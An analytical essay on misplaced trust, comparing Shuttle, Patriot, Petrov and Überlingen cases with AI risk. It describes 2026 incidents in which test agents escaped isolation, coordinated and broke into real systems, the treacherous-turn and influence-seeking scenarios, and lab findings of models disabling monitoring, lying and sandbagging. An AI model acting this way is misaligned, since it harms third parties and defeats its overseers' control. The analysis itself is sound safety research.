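
The most profitable level of trust was higher in countries where people trusted each other more, which is what we would expect if people there are also more honest. Advice to trust more or to trust less is therefore useful only to people who know how trustworthy those around them are. Income is a useful guide to the right amount of trust only when people survive their mistakes.

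### Estimates of catastrophe from AI

For the largest risks from AI, researchers can compare the public's judgments only with those of experts. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) does this using data from a forecasting tournament that the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022. The tournament included AI experts, experts on other threats, and "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well at predicting events over short periods. The table shows the median estimate of the chance that each technology will cause human extinction by 2100.

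| Group | AI | Nuclear technology |
|---|---|---|
| 89 superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Experts on the technology in question | 3% | 0.55% |
| 912 college graduates | 2% | – |

The experts' figures are about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear technology. Both groups considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear technology to cause extinction. Mandel observes that the public has long feared nuclear accidents more than experts do, but that the two roughly agree about AI. The agreement about AI depends on which experts one chooses, because the graduates' estimate of the risk was a third lower than the AI experts' but five times the superforecasters'.

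The public's estimate also depends heavily on how the question is asked. Karger has reported that people's typical estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause fell from about 5% to about 1 in 15 million when his team asked for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of rare events, such as deaths from lightning. Other questions don't ask for a probability. A quarter of Australians told Roy Morgan that AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years, up from 20% in 2023, but people could agree with that whether they put the chance at one in a thousand or one in two.

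Expert estimates are a weak benchmark too. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, but Mandel points out that nothing closely resembles the creation of machines more intelligent than people. Experts therefore have to argue from loose analogies, and their estimates of extinction from AI varied more widely than those of the other groups. People may also choose to work on AI safety because they already think AI is dangerous, while people who build AI have reasons to think it is safe. Knowing how a system works also isn't enough to predict how governments and companies will use it.

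Noetel cites forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and describes the forecasters as people with proven records. Superforecasters in Karger's tournament put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity at about 2%, but the 12% came from the AI experts, whom the organisers hadn't chosen for their forecasting records. People who forecast well on questions that resolve within a year or two may not do as well on questions about the end of the century. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. In a follow-up that year, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the questions resolved so far, and that the more accurate forecasters didn't agree on the long-term risk.

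In 1975, when no commercial reactor had yet had a core meltdown, a team under Norman Rasmussen told American regulators to expect one about every 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the world should have had 0.75 meltdown accidents by 2011, but it had three. The comparison is rough, because Rasmussen studied two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design, but the accidents still gave engineers a way to check his estimate. Survival until 2100 would barely help anyone judge between the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the estimate of 3%, because it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.9962/0.97, or 1.03.

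Some decisions don't require choosing between these estimates. If going ahead with advanced AI carried a 0.38% risk of extinction, it would be worthwhile only for someone who considers extinction less than 262 times as bad as the benefits are good (0.9962/0.0038). At 3%, the limit would be 32 times. Someone whose ratio is below 32 should therefore accept on either estimate, and someone whose ratio is above 262 should refuse on either, so only people in between need to know which group is right.

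## Accidents and near misses in which trust was misplaced

People estimated the risk of a Space Shuttle disaster, and NASA then flew the Shuttle often enough to test their estimates. Nobody can yet check estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe against a similar record.

### The Space Shuttle's risk of failure

On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

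NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011, and lost two. The other was *Columbia*, which broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people. If every flight carries the same risk p, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights is

1 − (1 − p)^135 − 135p(1 − p)^134

| Estimated risk per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
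|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.00135 | about 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |

Exactly two losses are about 260,000 times as likely if the engineers' estimate was right as if the managers' was. Someone who initially thought the managers were a thousand times more likely to be right should therefore have come to favour the engineers by about 260 to 1. Two losses are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. But even the lowest rate in that range is 180 times the managers' figure.

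NASA analysts looking back in 2011 estimated that the risk fell from about 1 in 10 on the early flights to 1 in 90 on the last ones. If they were right, even the engineers of 1986 were too confident about the vehicle as it was then.

The managers can't have got their number from experience. They had 24 flights without a loss before *Challenger*, and by the reasoning behind the rule of three, that record can't rule out a risk of 12% per flight. The record of other rockets didn't support their number either, since about 4% of earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Feynman reported that NASA officials dismissed this comparison because those rockets carried no crew. The officials treated the need for safety as evidence of it, arguing that with people on board, the probability of success had to be very close to 1.

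### How surviving a fault made it look safe

*Challenger* broke up because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Under the design, hot gas was never supposed to damage the rubber O-rings that sealed these joints. But engineers found an eroded ring after the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, and more in later years.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced what happened next in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, responded to the damage by running tests and calculating how much erosion a ring could survive. They concluded that the joint had enough margin to fly. The next Shuttle came back safely, which seemed to confirm the calculation, so they came to treat some erosion as normal. When worse damage appeared, they had to raise the limit only slightly to accept it. By 1985 gas had burned through a main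 ring and begun to erode the backup. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* recounts that Feynman thought NASA officials had "fooled themselves" by treating repeated O-ring erosion as a sign of resilience. He compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little reason to expect to survive the next.

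Each safe return was only weak evidence that erosion was harmless. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that erosion is harmless and that it destroys the Shuttle one time in ten. Seven safe returns with eroded rings should raise his confidence that it is harmless from 50% to only 68%. The erosion was also evidence against the design, because it showed that the designers didn't understand how the joint behaved. People at NASA gave too much weight to the safe returns and too little to the unexpected erosion.

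The evening before Challenger's launch, with very cold weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Those involved had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings, and saw no clear pattern. When the presidential commission added the flights without damage, the pattern was obvious. O-rings had suffered heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. The commission blamed both the faulty joint and the way NASA made the decision. The officials who gave final approval didn't know that the engineers had objected.

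Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank and made a hole in the shuttle's wing. Foam was not supposed to come off, but it had done so on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had pictures, and managers had come to see foam loss as a matter of repairs between flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in 2003 that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

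### Patriot crews who fired on allied aircraft

The Patriot is an American air defence system that detects and classifies targets by radar and can fire with little human involvement. Its crew may have about a minute to reconsider whether to trust it, compared with the years a Shuttle manager had. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. Ten days later, another battery shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

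The crew that fired on the Tornado trusted the system's classification of it as a radar-homing missile, so it seemed to be heading for them. The aircraft didn't identify itself as friendly, probably because its equipment had failed, and the battery lacked the communications that would have given the crew a wider picture of the airspace. A British military inquiry reported in 2004 that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It also found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

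The Defense Science Board, which advises the American defence department, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriots had engaged only nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. If it mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, so 82% of its alarms would be false. If it mistook one in 100,000, about 4% of its alarms would be false.

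No crew could use its own experience to tell these two systems apart, because most crews saw few alarms of any kind. The Board observed that the army had designed the system to operate largely automatically for heavy missile attacks. A level of trust that is appropriate during such an attack, when there are many missiles and few friendly aircraft nearby, can be far too high when the airspace is full of allied aircraft.

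Hesitating longer would also have been dangerous, since a crew that waits to be sure about a real missile may die, along with the people it is defending. The shootings are therefore good evidence that crews trusted the classification of aircraft too much, but not that crews should have been slower to fire on ballistic missiles.

### A missile warning that an officer disbelieved

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when the new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov reported a false alarm to his superiors.

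He doubted the warning because he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles and thought the system had gone into service too early. Ground radar also showed nothing, although it could not yet have seen missiles so far away. He later said he had thought the odds that the warning was real were about even. Soviet investigators found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches. His superiors reprimanded him for leaving gaps in his log.

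Petrov's best argument was that five missiles made little sense as an attack. If a real attack would start with so few missiles only one time in 100, while a faulty satellite could easily report any small number, then a report of five makes a false alarm much more likely. The argument would fail against an attacker who knew Soviet officers thought this way and began with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders.

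Accounts differ on how close this came to war. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, considered it the nearest the United States had come to an accidental nuclear war. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. But Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented a war, because a decision to launch needed confirmation from several sources. If so, other safeguards would have remained after a wrong report from Petrov, but nobody knows how well they would have worked with frightened leaders and only minutes to decide.

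### Two instructions at Überlingen

Petrov was right to distrust a machine, but a Russian airline crew should have trusted one on 1 July 2002. Their Tupolev was on course to collide with a Boeing freighter over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the plane's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb. The co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's pilots also descended, following an instruction from the same type of system. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

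The Tupolev's crew had some grounds for trusting the controller. Controllers normally see all the traffic, and the aircraft's operations manual treated their instructions as the most important protection against collisions and the automatic system as an extra. The crew could not see that this controller was working two stations alone while a colleague rested, or that maintenance had disabled some of his equipment and telephone lines.

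The crash also shows that well-placed trust can fail when other people trust something else. If both crews had followed their automatic systems, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If both had followed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev went below it. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed its automatic system, so the pilots most needed a common rule about which to follow.

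Germany's accident investigators concluded in 2004 that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew had wrongly descended, contrary to the automatic warning. They also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory international rules about such warnings, and the Swiss air traffic company, which had tolerated single-controller night shifts for years. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had already narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller instead of the automatic system. The near miss injured about 100 people, and Japan called for measures to prevent a repetition, but the international aviation authority did not make it clear until after Überlingen that pilots must follow the automatic warning.

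### AI agents that developers believed were isolated

AI developers test whether their models can break into computers by giving them hacking exercises in environments isolated from real systems. They switch off some safeguards for these tests to see what a model can do, so they depend heavily on the isolation. In 2026, two leading developers found that they had trusted it too much.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of such an environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the environment beforehand. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three people to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning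 and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had communicated with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had evidence against its belief well before then. It writes in its technical report that in late May an internal team saw an agent communicating without permission, and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the run could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, which OpenAI repaired before resuming testing on 7 July. Within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes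 the earlier incidents as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

Like the Shuttle program, OpenAI met an unexpected fault, dealt with part of it and carried on. But Vaughan had years of documents showing how engineers persuaded themselves to accept erosion. OpenAI's account covers a few weeks and doesn't establish whether anybody took the earlier episodes as a sign that the isolation was good enough. The leaders who handled the July outage apparently hadn't understood what the agents' communication meant, so ignorance may explain more of what happened than false reassurance does.

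OpenAI already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but hadn't applied it to these tests. OpenAI reports that the current version of this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI has improved the system using what it learned from the incident, so the version available in July might have done worse.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that in six of them its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic's mistake was simpler than OpenAI's. It and the outside company that ran the test environment had misunderstood each other, and both believed that the environment had no internet connection. The earliest incident dated from April, but nobody noticed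 until July. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed either.

The models were also misinformed, because Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access. They mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, another talked itself out of the correct conclusion, and a third stopped. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't fit what people intend. This is the company's judgement of its own product, and it was still discussing an outside review with METR when it published.

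The outside review of OpenAI's incident was limited as well. OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and its own investigation from the scope, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The reviewers had six days and far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues write that they often had to defer to its analysis and can't rule out that it misled them. Agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the records, though the reviewers found only small, obvious tests. Much like the developers, the reviewers relied on a system they had specific reasons to doubt because they had no practical way to do without it.

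No official inquiry comparable to those into the Shuttle accidents has reported on either company. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California sued the company in November. ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026) quotes California's attorney general calling the incident "completely foreseeable" and accusing OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development before safety. OpenAI responded that it had investigated and strengthened its safeguards. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 cases of losing control of agents in testing but made only 27 public. No court has yet tested the lawsuit's claims.

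### What case reports leave out

Accident reports, like records of Autopilot crashes and invented citations, leave out the occasions when the same trust did no harm. The people who discussed *Challenger*'s O-rings made a similar mistake when they looked only at flights with O-ring damage. Anthropic's review is unusual because it gives the total number of runs. The six runs were among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and Anthropic found no sign in the rest that Claude had broken into a real system. This isn't a reliable failure rate, because four of the six came from one exercise with one faulty set-up, and future tests may use more capable models.

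Accidents also reveal overtrust more readily than undertrust, so a collection of accident reports will contain plenty of overtrust even if undertrust is just as common. If NASA had postponed *Challenger*'s launch until a warm day, nobody would have investigated whether the engineers had been too cautious. The near misses that the public hears about are a biased sample too, because they tend to be the dramatic ones. Petrov's decision looks less exceptional when compared with how American officers handled false alarms. A 1980 report to the US Senate counted about 150 in the American warning system over 18 months, and officers recognised all of them as false, although a few led to a higher state of alert first.

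Knowing the outcome of a decision also affects how people judge it. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in a set of medical cases. The descriptions were identical except that some said the patient's injury was temporary and others that it was permanent. The anaesthetists rated the care appropriate less often when the injury was permanent, by 31 percentage points. People who judge OpenAI's on-call staff likewise know what the alert of 27 June led to, and they have not seen the other alerts that staff handled that month. OpenAI's own judgment was inconsistent. Its technical report states that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary, published on the same day, states that they "should have".

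### Individual judgement or organisations' incentives

In several of these cases, somebody in the organisation had better information than the person who made the decision. NASA's engineers put the risk a thousand times higher than its managers did. A team at OpenAI had seen the agents misbehave six weeks before the attack. Teaching the decision-makers to weigh evidence better would not have helped much, because the evidence either hadn't reached them or had too little influence on their decisions when it did.

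Incentives are an obvious explanation for misplaced trust, but their presence before a crash doesn't prove that they caused it, because they were also present on the flights that landed safely. NASA had promised frequent launches, the Swiss air traffic company could run a night shift with fewer staff, and AI companies compete to release models. Feynman wondered whether NASA's managers exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability to keep government money coming or sincerely believed their own figures. Vaughan expected to find managers knowingly breaking rules to meet a schedule, but concluded that they had mostly followed the rules and believed the Shuttle was safe to fly. In her account, pressure worked slowly, by shaping what everyone regarded as an acceptable risk.

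People also misread near misses even without schedule pressure. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people rated a manager whose project escaped disaster by luck about the same as one whose project simply succeeded. People who learned of earlier near misses also took greater risks. An organisation could therefore gradually come to accept more risk, as NASA did, even if its leaders applied no pressure, though pressure would presumably speed up the process.

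People can treat a near miss as a warning rather than as good news. OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning. But statements made soon after an incident are weak evidence of how a company will behave later. NASA reorganised its safety work after *Challenger*, yet the *Columbia* board found that NASA's safety staff still lacked the independence to stop a flight.

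Safety decisions depend heavily on who has the burden of proof. Thiokol's engineers later said that they had felt obliged to prove the *Challenger* launch unsafe, although NASA normally required contractors to show that a launch was safe. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but OpenAI both wrote the rule and enforces it. The *Columbia* board recommended that NASA give such decisions to an engineering authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs.

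## How misplaced trust could contribute to a catastrophe

The *Challenger* and Überlingen accidents together killed 78 people, and investigators could learn from both. To cause a global catastrophe, misplaced trust would have to do vastly more damage before anyone corrected the mistake. Nobody has seen this happen, so people who think it could happen argue by describing a possible chain of events. Evidence supports some of the steps in these chains, but others are conjecture.

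A chain of events is less likely than any single event in it. If a chain has five events, and each has a 50% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole chain has a probability of about 3% (0.5⁵). Detailed stories tend to sound more convincing than they should. But many different stories can end in the same kind of catastrophe, so the catastrophe is more likely than any one story about it.

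### An AI system that behaves well until nobody can stop it

Developers could come to trust a dangerous AI system because it behaved well whenever they checked it. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which this happens. Early AI systems make mistakes that occasionally cause accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing. Smarter systems make fewer mistakes, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Critics who predicted disaster have been wrong many times, and large industries now depend on the technology. Developers then build a far more capable system and test it in isolation, where it behaves better and better as they improve it. They release it, and once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating and pursues its own goals. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

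The people in this story have good data about systems too weak to gain anything from betrayal, and they mistakenly apply it to a system strong enough to gain a lot. A system can also turn on people without deceiving them first. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, but it later discovers that it could put electrodes in the sponsor's brain instead.

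*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) explains how an AI system that seeks influence could arise without anybody intending it. Training tries out many versions of a system and keeps those that score well. A version that seeks influence will score well if it understands its situation, because good scores lead developers to deploy it. Choosing systems that seem honest may not help, since this also rewards systems that are good at seeming honest.

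Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, which makes the problem more likely. But training changes systems gradually, so developers might produce honest systems before any system is sophisticated enough to fake honesty. In his story, influence-seeking systems first gain influence by providing useful services and sensible advice. They turn against people only when society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack. If people handle small failures well until then, there may never be a medium-sized failure to warn them.

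The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, lists three conditions for losing control of an AI system. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so.

The evidence is strongest for some of the abilities an AI model would need to mislead the people who test and monitor it. Leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so their good behaviour in those tests is weak evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. In laboratory experiments, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions.

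There is less evidence that models would do such things unprompted. Researchers designed these experiments to bring out bad behaviour, and the models typically failed in basic ways or got caught. The experts also judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that AI agents couldn't work alone for long enough to escape control permanently. That judgement looks dated given the scale on which agents coordinated when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. However, a system can break out of a test without having a hidden long-term aim.

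People do relax their oversight of a system as they gain experience with it. Claude Code's users, for example, began letting it act without approving each step. The last stage of a catastrophe, in which the system does irreversible damage, remains conjecture.

Studying a model's internal workings could help developers judge its aims when testing its behaviour can't, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current methods of explaining models' outputs as unreliable. Developers who trust a model because of good test results are therefore relying partly on an assumption about its aims that they can't yet check.

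### A false warning in a nuclear crisis

Nuclear commanders could trust an automated system too much even if it had no aims of its own. The system might give a false warning of attack or recommend a launch. If the officers on duty believed it and their leaders had no better information, their leaders might order a launch before anyone found the mistake.

Nuclear warning systems have given false alarms many times. On 9 November 1979, American air defence computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack and stood down. Petrov and the American officers who dealt with other false alarms also recognised that the warnings were false. This record is evidence against the idea that officers believe whatever a machine reports.

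Evidence that officers might believe a false warning comes from less serious settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in aviation and monitoring in which people missed problems that an automated aid had failed to flag, and followed its advice when it was wrong. It also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. In another study, people deciding whether to launch simulated drone strikes reversed most decisions that a robot contradicted, though they weren't trained officers and nobody could die.

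A commander could also follow a false warning without trusting the system too much. Suppose a system detects every attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, about 99% of its warnings on such days will be false. If the chance rises to one in 1,000 during a severe crisis, a warning has a 91% chance of being real. A commander who reasons perfectly and believes the warning will still be wrong 9% of the time. Better judgement can't remove this risk, but a more reliable system or more time to decide could reduce it.

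AI could make the problem worse by combining satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single assessment. In 1979 the officers found the mistake by comparing separate sources. If they had seen only a single probability, they might not have known that the sources conflicted. This is conjecture, since governments publish little about how they use AI in nuclear command.

Critics of the idea that AI could cause human extinction take the danger of trusting it with nuclear weapons seriously. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, points out that a flawed and not very intelligent system could do enormous harm if it controlled these weapons. The paper says everyone can agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.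 But a person who has five minutes to approve a machine's recommendation may do whatever it recommends, despite being formally in control.

The last link in this chain has more support than in the others because nuclear weapons already exist. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. Other researchers dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere.

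### Handing over decisions step by step

People could also lose control slowly, even if no warning is false and no AI system turns against them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI systems did this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have less reason to look after people. People could still vote and choose what to buy, but they would have little money to spend and little power to make governments act on their votes.

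Competition would push companies and governments to rely on AI. A company that has people check every decision will lose business to one that lets AI systems decide, and a government that refuses to use AI will fall behind its rivals. People will stop learning skills that they expect machines to replace, which will make the machines harder to do without. Companies that profit from AI can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of AI.

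In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but lose influence. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. In the more extreme outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford basic necessities.

Trust contributes to this process by making each step look harmless. Suppose that each time a society hands a decision to AI, its chance of being able to reverse course falls to 95% of what it was. That loss might seem acceptable in return for a better service. After 20 such steps, the chance would be 36% of its original level (0.95²⁰), even though nobody agreed to give up most of it.

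There is evidence for some of the early links. People do rely on AI output without checking it, and the Polish colonoscopy study is weak evidence that skills can fade. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes on AI with today's oil states, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so the comparison can't show what would happen if a government needed neither.

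The later links are speculation. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, so the economy still depends heavily on people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect of AI on overall employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers. It calls the idea that individual losses of autonomy could add up to wider effects on society "highly speculative" and notes that researchers have no good way to measure such effects. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the process as a flowchart from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and people who can't meet their basic needs. The flowchart makes the argument easier to examine but adds no evidence that one step will lead to the next.

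In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts treat people as passive, because they include feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that would slow it down. People who lose jobs or influence organise, strike and vote for politicians who promise to protect them. Past societies have resisted technologies and changed how they used them.

Kulveit and colleagues expected part of this objection, and reply that people may see what is happening and still fail to stop it, because economic pressure weakens the political and cultural means of resisting. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they will mostly be poorly directed, and that countries that slow down will fall behind. Jedlička's objection is still a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect safety, since he thinks fear of advanced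 AI could itself cause major social conflict.

In this account, misplaced trust matters less than the pressure to compete. A minister who fully understands the danger may still hand decisions to AI because rival countries are doing so. Better judgement would help only if it led many countries to agree on limits.

### Trusting assurances during a race

Countries and companies that want to agree on limits have to trust each other's promises, and the public has to trust developers who promise that they aren't cutting corners to win a development race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *AI race*, the model fits any technology whose first developer gains most of the benefits and can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions.

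In the model, each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is s, the chance of a disaster is 1 − s. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks losing to its rival is as bad as a disaster.

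Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The rival will therefore hold back only if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ / e

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader can't go above a safety level of 0.2 without its rival overtaking it, so the chance of disaster is at least 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its safety level, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

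When teams don't know anybody's skill, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of 1/(ne) or 1, whichever is lower. This assumes that skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The table shows the average chance of disaster under the same assumption when well-informed leading teams choose the highest safety level that keeps them ahead of their rivals.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everybody knows everyone's skill |
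|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

*Racing to the precipice* models a race to build AI as a simple game, in which more teams and more enmity between them both raise the danger of disaster. The danger also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, which the abstract calls surprising. A team that knows it has a close rival has a stronger reason to take risks than one that might be far ahead. These results follow from the rules of the game and aren't forecasts.

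Every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its choice is and races anyway, so a race can end in disaster without misplaced trust. Trust matters if the teams can make promises. Suppose two teams have complete enmity and don't know either team's skill. If both promise full safety and keep their promises, there is no disaster. If one secretly breaks its promise, it does best by cutting its safety from 1 to about 0.82. It then wins two-thirds of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 12%. If neither trusts the other, they race and the chance is 50%. In this example, even misplaced trust is safer for the world than mutual distrust.

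The public's trust in developers could remove outside pressure to be safe. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Only a few governments had begun to make some of these practices legal duties, and the rest remained largely voluntary. The report adds that competition can push companies to put speed ahead of safety, and that companies keep much of the relevant information private. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a safety plan is sincere.

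There is less evidence that people believe these assurances. The surveys found that few Australians trust technology companies to make AI safe, and that most people across 47 countries want regulation. Governments may leave safety to developers because they fear losing the race or don't know what rules to write. In that case they rely on the companies' promises without trusting them, and a more sceptical public wouldn't change much.

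Competition doesn't always reward carelessness. Uber and Cruise closed their driverless car programmes after notorious crashes, while Waymo expanded. But customers and regulators could respond because the crashes were visible and harmed few people. A company that ran a small risk of causing a global catastrophe might look successful until the catastrophe happened.

### Refusing sound warnings and protection

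People could also fail to prevent a catastrophe because they distrust something that would protect them. The Covid-19 pandemic gives the clearest evidence that refusing protection can kill on a large scale. In 2023 Katherine Jia and colleagues estimated that vaccination would have prevented at least 232,000 deaths among unvaccinated American adults between May 2021 and September 2022. Because vaccines were free and widely available by then, many of these people had chosen not to be vaccinated, though not always out of distrust.

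Refusing a vaccine can also endanger people who accept it. Suppose each person with a new disease would infect five others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine prevents infection in 90% of the people who receive it. If 10% of people refuse it, 81% are immune, each case leads to an average of 0.95 new cases, and the outbreak dies out. If 20% refuse, each case leads to 1.4 new cases and the disease keeps spreading. In a much deadlier pandemic, that difference could be catastrophic, but people might also be far more willing to accept a vaccine if they saw their neighbours dying.

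Governments can make the same mistake about each other. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to banning all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven inspections a year to catch secret underground tests, but the Soviet Union offered only three because it suspected the inspectors would spy. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, and the two countries carried out more than 1,000 of them afterwards. Distrust can therefore block an agreement, although in this case it may have been justified, since either side might have cheated.

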